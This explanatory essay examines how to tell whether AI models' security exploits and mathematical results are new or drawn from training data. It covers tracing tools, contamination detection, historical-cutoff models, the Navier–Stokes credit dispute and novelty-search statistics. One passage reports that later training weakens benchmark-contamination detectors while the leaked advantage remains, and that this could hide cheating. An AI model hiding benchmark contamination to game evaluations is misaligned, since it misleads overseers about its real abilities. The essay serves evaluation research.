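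Singh created 2,048 small tasks in Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. Each task offers four options for a missing value. The correct one is an arbitrary private fact, so a model can't work it out and has to either remember it or guess. For each model and language, Singh trained one version on the answers to half the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half. Each task could then serve as its own comparison:

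effect = average over all tasks of (accuracy of the version that saw the answer − accuracy of the version that did not)

| Model and language | Had not seen the answer | Had seen the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 points |

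Seeing the answers raised scores in all four cases. It still raised them by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when he or she renamed the parts of the database or program. So rewording a test does not reliably remove the advantage of having seen it.

The effects are small for such heavy exposure. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training examples, yet even the best version was right only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the size of the effect depends partly on Singh's settings, because the experiment applied the changes from this extra training at reduced strength.

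Singh's experiment doesn't justify subtracting 3 to 11 points from a security benchmark score. Singh fine-tuned models on made-up facts rather than studying web text they had seen in pretraining. A model can often work out a real flaw by reading the code, which makes memory less useful than in Singh's tasks. But a published exploit contains much more information than the answer to a four-option question.

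### Old techniques and new flaws

If testers solved all these problems and a model did equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff, that would be strong evidence that it had not relied on remembered answers to particular flaws. It would not show that the model had used a new technique, because it could apply techniques published before the cutoff to both groups. For example, Mythos Preview may have exploited all 12 smart contracts with methods that people described years ago. ExploitBench's randomised checks have the same limitation.

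A model can also use a new technique on an old flaw. Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2023-6702 by a route that had apparently never been published, although the flaw and some exploits for it were already public. A date split sorts results by when each flaw became public, regardless of whether the technique had been described before. It would therefore put this success in the earlier group, where it would add to the suspicion that the model was relying on memory.

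## Can a solution be traced to the training data?

A date split compares groups of flaws, so it cannot show where a particular solution came from. To find that out, researchers can search the training data for the solution, estimate which documents contributed to it, or train a model without the relevant material and see whether it still succeeds. The companies whose models find zero-days keep their training data secret, so almost all of this work uses smaller, open models.

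### Searching an open corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the data its Olmo models learned from. They run to trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, so nobody can scan all of them for every query. Infini-gram, a search tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, uses an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

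1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All the occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. "To be" starts entries 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find those entries, the computer checks the middle entry, works out which half of the list the phrase must be in, and repeats with that half. Searching a list of four trillion positions takes only about 42 steps.

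Liu and colleagues also used the index to predict human-written text. For each token, they found the longest run of words just before it that also occurred in the corpus, then looked up which token followed that run there. This predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time. Because much of ordinary writing repeats earlier writing, a short match is poor evidence of copying.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that applies this kind of search to a model's answers. The system takes an average of 4.5 seconds to compare an answer of about 450 tokens with the model's entire training data, including the data from later training. It highlights the passages that appear word for word in that data and shows the documents that contain them.

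According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a similar tool called SimpleTrace finds the longest passage starting at each token of the answer that also occurs in the corpus, and drops any passage that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the words in each passage to find the rare passages. Two words that each make up 1% of the corpus score 1 in 10,000, while two that each occur once in 100,000 words score 1 in 10 billion, so a match on the second pair is much more informative. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each passage it keeps.

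The same paper points out a flaw in OLMoTrace, which joins overlapping matches into one. Suppose one document contains "the gate closes too slowly" and another contains "too slowly for safety". If a model writes "the gate closes too slowly for safety", OLMoTrace could highlight the whole phrase, although no document contains it. A new combination of known parts could therefore look like a copied passage.

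The location of the matching text within an answer also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments that an Olmo model made in several languages, and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any language. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. An exploit could similarly contain a lot of standard code that matches the training data and a decisive step that doesn't.

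For a closed model, outsiders can search only public text that its developer probably used. A match is good evidence that the model could have seen the solution. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it couldn't have, because the developer may have used other material and a search for matching wording can miss the same idea in different words.

### Paraphrases, translations and renamed code

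Consider three descriptions of the slow ticket gate:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The gate stays open long enough for two people. |
| Paraphrase | A pair of passengers can pass before the barrier shuts. |
| Spanish translation | La barrera tarda tanto en cerrarse que pueden pasar dos personas. |

Training on any of these would expose a model to information about the flaw, but no two of them share even two consecutive words. Code has the same problem, since `total = total + fare` and `s += f` can both add a fare to a running total, but a search for one will not find the other.

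*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how high tools ranked the true source of a piece of code after the names in it were changed. A tool scored 1 if the source came first, a half if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on. OLMoTrace scored higher than the rival method on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name, but averaged 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on pieces longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name broke the code into shorter matches, which also appeared in many unrelated documents.

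Tools that compare sets of small fingerprints handle renaming better because they don't need one long unbroken match. They can still miss a program that does the same thing in a different way. A search for shared ideas, like that of Spiesberger and colleagues, can catch such programs but takes much more work.

### Estimating a document's influence

Finding a matching document doesn't prove that the model used it, and a document can shape an answer without sharing any of its words. Ruis and colleagues studied simple sums using influence estimation, a way to calculate how an answer would change if the model had been trained without a particular document.

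Let θ be the model's actual parameters and θ₋ₓ the parameters it would have had without document x. If f measures how probable the answer is, the exact effect of removing x is

f(θ₋ₓ) − f(θ)

The estimate avoids retraining the model to find θ₋ₓ by assuming that removing one of n documents moves the parameters only slightly:

f(θ₋ₓ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

This is the formula from Ruis and colleagues' experiment, except for the sign and the factor 1/n, which differ because this version gives the effect of removing a document. H again corrects for curvature.

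A one-parameter model shows how the estimate works and where it fails. Suppose training sets the parameter to the average of ten numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each, which makes H equal to 1. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the average by (5 − 14)/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers add up to 36 and average 4.

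The error is much larger when someone removes many items at once. If five of the numbers are 10 and five are 0, the average is again 5. Adding the estimates for removing each of the five 10s predicts a change of −2.5, but the true change is −5, because only zeros are left.

Duplicates would be a serious problem for tracing an exploit, because popular code exists in many copies. If a hundred websites host the repaired Kerberos code, removing one copy will hardly affect a model that has learned from the other 99. Each copy therefore gets a low score, even if removing all hundred would stop the model from finding the FreeBSD flaw. Researchers can group the copies, but only after finding them.

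Computation is another limit. Researchers have to approximate H, which has about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, and calculate ∇L for every document they want to score. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers of large models usually stop before that.

Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty. A model can learn a technique from its own successful attempt at a practice task, so there may be no document to trace it to. The most influential training item would then be a practice task, which might contain a strong hint or none.

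### Guessing what a model has seen

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, using its average error over T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gives every token 10%. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before, but a standard copyright notice also has a low loss because it is predictable. More careful methods compare the loss with that of another model that has not seen the text.

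Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training data, so it requires a candidate document. Someone who already suspects the 2007 Kerberos advisory could test for it, but couldn't use the test to find it. The test also often requires the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which developers of closed models rarely let outsiders see for text of their choice.

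Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that contamination detectors can fail even when researchers have full access to a model. They trained models on half the questions from six tests, then checked how well ten detectors could distinguish those questions from the held-back half. A detector that guesses has a 50% chance of ranking a randomly chosen leaked question above a held-back one. Before further training, several simple detectors did so about 73% of the time, and one that used a comparison model reached 89%.

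After further training, all ten detectors did worse, yet the model kept much of its unfair advantage from the leaked questions. One contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a version that went through the same stages without those questions. When the researchers instead contaminated models as a last step, after they were already good at reasoning, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing.

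Detectors can miss leaked questions partly because the contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen, much as Spiesberger and colleagues' model improved on held-back questions. A detector that checks for unusual confidence on the leaked questions has little to find if the model is confident on the unseen ones too.

Wang and colleagues warn that a developer could use this to hide cheating. Reasoning models normally go through several stages of training, which could also weaken the traces of an accidental leak. So if a detector finds no sign that a model saw an exploit, that is only weak evidence that it didn't.

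Test designers can plant canary strings, which are unique random markers, in their files. Developers can then search for the marker and remove those files before training. If they don't, outsiders can test whether the model can reproduce the marker. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that reproduces it correctly was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

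A model that can complete a canary marker may have seen it only on a web page that discussed the test without giving the answers. Failing to complete the marker doesn't rule out exposure either, because the model may have learned from a copy of the questions that left it out. Canaries also work only if someone plants them beforehand, and nobody planted one in the 2007 advisory.

### Training with the material left out

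If researchers leave the relevant material out of the training data, they don't have to search for it afterwards. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test of whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

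Nobody appears to have run Hassabis's test with a model as capable as today's best, but several people have trained smaller models on old texts. The Chinese news report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; 张, 2026) describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. Hla then told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it failed most of the time. It tended to imitate the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

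Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which helped him connect gravity with acceleration. If the model had then derived general relativity, the hint would have been partly responsible. Training data with a 1911 cutoff could also include one of the theory's main ideas, because Einstein published the principle behind the thought experiment in 1907 and developed it further in 1911.

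In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on text from the web. In an experiment closer to the question about workarounds, they showed models of both kinds a few example programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models trained on old text solved far fewer than the modern ones, although they slowly improved with size.

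All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was shown a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function. It only changed a plus to a minus, but to do so it had to understand that decoding reverses encoding. The model had never read about digital computers, but its solution was still a routine variation on the example.

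The old-text models have other handicaps besides missing knowledge. They were trained on books and newspapers converted from page images by software that makes many mistakes. In one comparison, models trained on such text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Cleaning up the text raised this to about 70%. A failure to discover something could therefore come from bad transcription. It could also come from the model's small size, so these failures are weak evidence about much larger models.

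If talkie did succeed, its solution might have come from later knowledge that leaked into the training data. Despite filtering, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and Levine and colleagues found that it had also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later knowledge can get in through a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one. The researchers had to avoid the best transcription software because it inserted modern facts into the text. They also used Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations, and this training led an earlier version to respond in numbered lists, like a web article.

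*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models for such leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For each event, it measures how much probability a model assigns to a description and whether the model can answer a question about the event. A correct answer about an event after the model's training cutoff is a sign of a leak. But the test can miss leaks, because a model may be unable to recall an event that was in its training data. It also favours famous events, because a modern model selected them.

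Rising surprise also doesn't prove that a training cutoff has worked. *Lüshi-1840*, a model of classical Chinese, is supposed to have been trained on nothing written after 1840. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures the model's surprise, year by year, at histories that scholars compiled after that date. Surprise rises for the later years, as it should. But it also rises for other models trained on older texts, including one whose training data contain the history in the test.

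For a discovery test, a leak about the discovery itself matters more than a general leak. One misdated page from a physics textbook might help a model derive general relativity, while knowing who was president in 1936 won't.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of historical models, warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge relates to the question only indirectly. This would, however, be much cheaper than training a historical model.

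Some researchers expect language models to fail Hassabis's test however large they are. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns, and could not have deduced its premises, because deduction starts from premises. Einstein therefore needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do the deductions if given the premises, but that it lacks the means to come up with them.

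An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, offers some support. According to 张, he and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law for each system. The model was specialised for orbits, so the result may not apply to a large language model trained on centuries of physics writing. Mullainathan also considers an AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, even though it drew on ideas already in the literature. Zahavy explains why the leap is hard, but only a test can show that a model cannot make it.

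In security, researchers could choose a more modest target by training a model on text and code from before 2007 and seeing whether it arrives at return-oriented programming. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and there may not be enough code from that period to train a strong model.

### What closed laboratories would have to disclose

Even if a company published all the web pages it trained a model on, outsiders could not rule out that the model had learned a technique elsewhere. They would also need to know about at least four other kinds of material.

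| Material | How it could contain the solution |
|---|---|
| Licensed text and code | A private archive may describe a technique that never appeared on the open web |
| Synthetic data, which other models wrote | The other model may have learned the technique from a document that is not in the new model's data |
| Purchased security training environments | A practice task may require the technique, or include a worked solution |
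| Users' conversations | A researcher may have pasted in an unpublished exploit or corrected the model's attempt |

Synthetic data are especially hard to trace, because outsiders would also need to know what the model that generated them had learned. Talkie's numbered lists, for example, are a harmless habit passed on from another model, even though Talkie's pretraining corpus contained no modern documents.

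For the security environments, we would need the hints, the worked solutions and the records of the model's early attempts, as well as a list of tasks. Suppose a model practised on a task that only one unusual technique could solve. The list alone wouldn't show whether the model learned the technique from a person's worked solution or found it by trial and error. In the second case, the model came up with the technique itself, even though it then became part of the training.

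Users' conversations may be the most sensitive of the four, since they can contain ideas that nobody has published. An ordinary search for prior art would miss those ideas, and the company cannot simply publish the conversations to show whether a solution appeared in them.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

This question became public in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

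Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for about a year. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make a breakthrough |
| 22 August | They have a computer-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction |
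| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two famous problems have fallen, and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to their Codex sessions or had trained on them. According to Buckmaster's statement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company replied that the model had not looked up user data but did not answer a second question about training. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as writing, "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

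OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also said the agents had no live web access and nobody had looked at the pair's prompts. At first, OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that training on anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

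The next day, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. If that is right, his prompts from the August breakthrough, the most important period, had no influence. But the project had lasted about a year, and the statement does not mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI's two statements are compatible because the stronger one covers fewer prompts.

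The proofs alone can't settle the question. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and that the results for the Euler equations also differ because its agents needed no outside force, while the pair used one. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also says the approaches appear to be different. Such differences make direct copying less likely, but a draft could still have helped the model indirectly.

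Similarities between the proofs would not prove copying either, because both groups had the same public source. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two mathematicians had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but the force they needed was not smooth. Both groups appear to have found ways to make it smooth.

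The rumour also gave OpenAI useful information, even if it contained no mathematics. People who hear that someone has solved a problem have more reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. OpenAI's staff also steered the work. After the agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

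Users can do little to check what happens to their ideas. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' conversations by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. Notebookcheck describes a complaint from another mathematician, Thom, who turned training off on 29 June. Users cannot verify that the setting works, or tell from it whether their earlier chats were used. Willison asks what companies mean when they say they use data to improve their models. They could mean anything from counting common errors to training on the full text of a conversation.

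The Next Web notes that no independent process has tested the competing accounts of what Buckmaster and OpenAI said in private. An independent reviewer could check OpenAI's training records for the pair's sessions. If the sessions were absent and no synthetic data came from them, that would settle the question about training. Otherwise, the reviewer would still have to work out whether the sessions affected the proof.

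## How is a claim of novelty checked and reported?

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training records, so they usually check a claim of novelty against the public record and what people in the field know. In a thorough check, the people making the claim first state exactly what they think is new. Someone then searches for prior art, and specialists who had no part in the claim examine the solution. Someone also reads the transcript for sources that the model cited or opened. Finally, the people making the claim publish enough detail for others to challenge it.

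### Ten "unsolved" problems

The first step matters. In October 2025, OpenAI had to retract a claim because of how its staff had worded it. The claim concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

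Bloom objected, explaining that "open" on the site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. The Decoder reports that the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

Between the first post and the third, a claim to have found an old answer became a claim to have solved an unsolved problem, though the mathematics had not changed. Olson makes the opposite mistake in her column when she accuses GPT-5 of passing off other people's answers as its own. Bubeck and Bloom both say GPT-5 pointed to the earlier papers, but people describing its work lost that information.

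A problem listed as open may already have a published solution, because such a list is not the result of a literature search. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's list went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that has built a benchmark from the list to make claims of novelty more rigorous, counts 652 of its 1,217 problems as unsolved. Some of those may have answers in the literature too. Similarly, the label "zero-day" means only that a program's maintainers did not know about a flaw, so others may have known about it already.

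OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the company published outside mathematicians' remarks with the announcement. Bloom was one of them, and a good choice of reviewer, having already contradicted OpenAI in public.

### Two tests from patent law

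A patent application lists the parts of the invention in written claims, so the examiner knows what to search for. The examiner checks whether the invention is new. It is not new if a single earlier source discloses every part of it. The examiner also checks whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and can combine several sources to decide this.

The 2007 US Supreme Court case *KSR v. Teleflex* shows why patent law needs both tests. The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed point. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors already existed. The court held that joining them this way was obvious because a skilled designer would have seen the benefit.

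The two tests also give different answers for some of the models' discoveries:

| Discovery | Does one earlier source contain all of it? | Would a skilled person have found it obvious? |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD flaw | None known | Probably, if they knew about the Kerberos flaw and the code's history |
| OpenBSD flaw | None known | Probably not, since reviewers missed it for 27 years |
| Reliable exploit for CVE-2023-6702 | None known | Unclear, since two experts had the idea but thought it too complex |
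| HAWK attack | None known | Disputed, since one specialist thinks only a modest step was missing |

The first question separates none of these cases, so a report that answers only that question leaves out most of what people disagree about.

Patent lawyers also know that inventions look more obvious in hindsight. Since *Graham v. John Deere* in 1966, US courts have therefore considered evidence from before the invention, such as other people's failed attempts to solve the problem. This kind of evidence is useful for judging whether a model's solution is novel too, though it is stronger for famous mathematical problems than for software flaws.

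Other parts of patent law apply less well here. An inventor cannot patent a device that has already been published, even if they reinvented it without having read about it. A patent search therefore checks whether an idea is new to the world, in Boden's historical sense, not whether a model took it from its training data.

The person of ordinary skill in patent law is a legal fiction, someone who knows all the relevant prior art but has only ordinary imagination. A language model trained on most of a field's literature resembles this person more than any human expert does. But checkers need to ask what skilled people would have done without the model, because if the model were the standard, everything it found would count as obvious.

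### How often does apparent novelty fail?

Gupta and Pruthi made the most direct measurement in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were newly written proposals on topics the experts had named as their specialities, and the other 14 were examples that earlier research teams had published to show what their systems could do.

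The experts had to assume that each document was plagiarised and try to find the source. They considered only papers published by April 2024, the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the new proposals. They scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works. When an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

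The source papers' authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Five of the 14 showcased examples were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals, but these numbers are too small to show that the showcased examples were worse.

In one of the showcased examples, the model had reworded a published method, renaming a "weighted adjacency matrix" as a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had not spotted the source. That study asked its reviewers to rate novelty and feasibility, and they rated the models' proposals as more novel than those written by people. The task reviewers are given evidently affects what they find.

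Experts who expect plagiarism can also see it where there is none. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this risk, so they asked the source papers' authors to check the accusations. The published scores imply that those authors judged 18 accusations and confirmed 12. Gupta and Pruthi also think the experts probably missed some sources, because a thorough search takes so long.

The 24% combines two kinds of failure. Seven documents scored 5, and most people would agree that their methods were not new. The five that scored 4 mixed several earlier works without credit. That is bad scholarship, but some of those combinations could still be new.

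The study does not show that models copy more than people do, because the experts did not examine any human proposals the same way. It also cannot show that the copied ideas came from training data, because the system retrieved related papers for the model before the model wrote anything. The rates may not apply to exploits either. An exploit has to work on a particular program, so an old one is often harder to copy unchanged than a research proposal, which only has to sound promising.

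### Can software do the search?

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find copied ideas. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, then checked how many of the copies each tool caught.

| Tool | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching a database of papers | 51.3% |
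| GPT-4o, searching a database of papers | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system (36 copies only) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector (36 copies only) | 0% |

The models usually identified a copy when they were given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the right paper. When they had to search for it, they missed between 31% and 49% of the copies. Real cases are probably harder, since each test proposal was a disguised copy of a single paper. The test contained only copies, so it doesn't show how often the tools would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy.

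Newer models are probably better at searching. GPT-5 found ten papers that the maintainer of the list of Erdős problems had missed. This ability led to OpenAI's mistaken claim, but it could also help prevent similar mistakes if people use the model to look for prior art before they announce a result.

### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing makes novelty more likely, but how much more depends on how often the search misses prior art and how common new techniques are. Suppose models produce 1,000 candidate techniques, of which 50 (5%) are new and 950 are old. If a search misses prior art 20% of the time, it finds nothing for 190 of the old techniques. It also finds nothing for the 50 new ones, assuming it never mistakes an unrelated document for prior art. Of the 240 techniques with an empty search, only 50 are new, or about 21%.

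In general, if b is the share of candidates that are new and m is the share of old techniques whose prior art the search misses, then

P(new | the search finds nothing) = b / (b + (1 − b) × m)

Here is the result for several miss rates. The last two are the rates that Gupta and Pruthi measured for models searching a database.

| Miss rate | Old techniques that get through | All empty searches | Share that are new |
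|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 69 | 72% |
| 20% | 190 | 240 | 21% |
| 31.5% | 299 | 349 | 14% |
| 48.7% | 463 | 513 | 10% |

The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for exploits. If half the candidates were new, and a search that misses 20% of known exploits found no match for one of them, the chance that it was new would rise to 83%. An attack that beats every published attack on a cipher is more likely to be new, before any search, than an ordinary exploit.

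A second search helps if it would catch what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each miss 20% would together miss only 4%, which raises the chance of novelty from 21% after one search to 57% after two if neither finds the idea. But two people who search the same English-language databases with similar keywords will often miss the same sources. Searching in different places, such as conference talks, lists of old software fixes and write-ups from hacking competitions, and describing the idea in several ways works better. A search of an open training corpus can also help if the idea is not disguised.

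### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A document search cannot find a technique that people know but have never written down. If a tenth of existing techniques are like this, even the most careful literature search will miss at least 10% of existing techniques. In the example above, a search that finds nothing could then raise the probability of novelty to at most about 34%.

Some experts keep a technique secret because it is valuable to them, as exploit sellers do and as IBM's designers did with differential cryptanalysis. Others consider a trick too minor to publish, or pass it on in conversation. Heelan searched for a written version of GPT-5.2's hardest exploit and found none, but the suspicion that practitioners already knew it could still be correct.

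Practitioners can be asked whether a solution is new, but those who profit from keeping it secret have a reason not to reveal it, and others may wrongly believe, once they see it, that they would have thought of it. It would be fairer to ask several specialists how they would approach the problem before showing them the model's solution. If two of them had already proposed the same approach, it was probably known, or at least something specialists could work out.

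If a technique turns out to be common knowledge that was never written down, it is new to the training data but not to the world. The model may still have derived it independently.

When judging novelty, patent law usually disregards what other people have kept secret, because the public has learned nothing from it. A security report that followed the same rule could describe a trick as new when attackers had been using it for years.

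### Reviewers, transcripts and the chance to object

Outside review supports a claim of novelty only if someone asks the reviewers about novelty. The security firms that work with Anthropic check whether its findings are real, which they can do without knowing whether anyone has described the same idea before.

Other people also need evidence they can examine. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) says that "nothing is reproducible", because Anthropic's main announcements didn't include reproduction steps. This is now less true of individual flaws, since the documents Anthropic publishes through its ledger include those steps.

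Reproducing a flaw still doesn't show how the model found it. To see that, readers need the transcript and a list of the files, papers and web pages available to the model. For ExploitBench, for example, Lee and Brumley have published their code, the complete software environment for each flaw, and the transcripts for the public models. They locked every component to one version, because an exploit that works today may fail after an update. In each environment, the model can read the program's history up to and including the repair, so anyone who reads a transcript can check whether the model took an idea from those files.

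Full publication lets critics respond quickly. Anthropic released its attacks on HAWK and AES on 28 July 2026, and Green discussed both the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). Critics could not examine the withheld browser exploits in this way.

### Hash commitments

A company that has to keep an exploit secret can publish a hash of the file, then use the hash later to prove that it had the file on that date. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and exploits. Each is a string of 56 characters calculated from a file with a standard function, SHA-3-224. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to construct a different file that produces the same string.

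Such a commitment can settle some disputes about priority. If another team publishes the same exploit in June and Anthropic reveals the file behind its April hash in August, readers can be sure that Anthropic did not copy the June version. But the hash cannot show whether someone else had the exploit in March, or whether a model or a person wrote the file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty".

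A claimant could also cheat by posting hashes of many guesses and revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic reduced this risk by saying roughly what each file was about and promising to release all of them. It set a deadline of 135 days after reporting each flaw, so any file about a flaw reported by the date of the post was due by 20 August.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the file, but it does not appear to have done so for any of the 15. The post still shows all the hashes, and its only recorded edit, on 9 April, changed the list of authors. Some of the flaws do seem to have become public, however. The table compares the April descriptions with the CVE list that Anthropic published on 2 November. The matches are inferences from short descriptions, and Anthropic has not confirmed them in that list.

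| Subject in April | Hashes | Likely match in November |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator access from an ordinary account | 6 | A FreeBSD flaw fits two of the hashes, and two Linux flaws may fit others |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | A certificate flaw in Botan, or possibly one in wolfSSL, fits one |
| Web browsers | 2 | None clear |
| A program that runs virtual machines | 1 | A flaw in Firecracker |
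| A phone's lock screen | 1 | None clear |
| Crashing an operating system remotely | 1 | None clear |
| A Linux flaw that reveals a memory address | 1 | None clear |

Some gaps are unsurprising, because the November list covers only open-source software. But even a correct match does not verify the April commitment, because the later ledger uses a longer hash of a differently structured document. To verify an April hash, readers need the exact file that Anthropic had in April.

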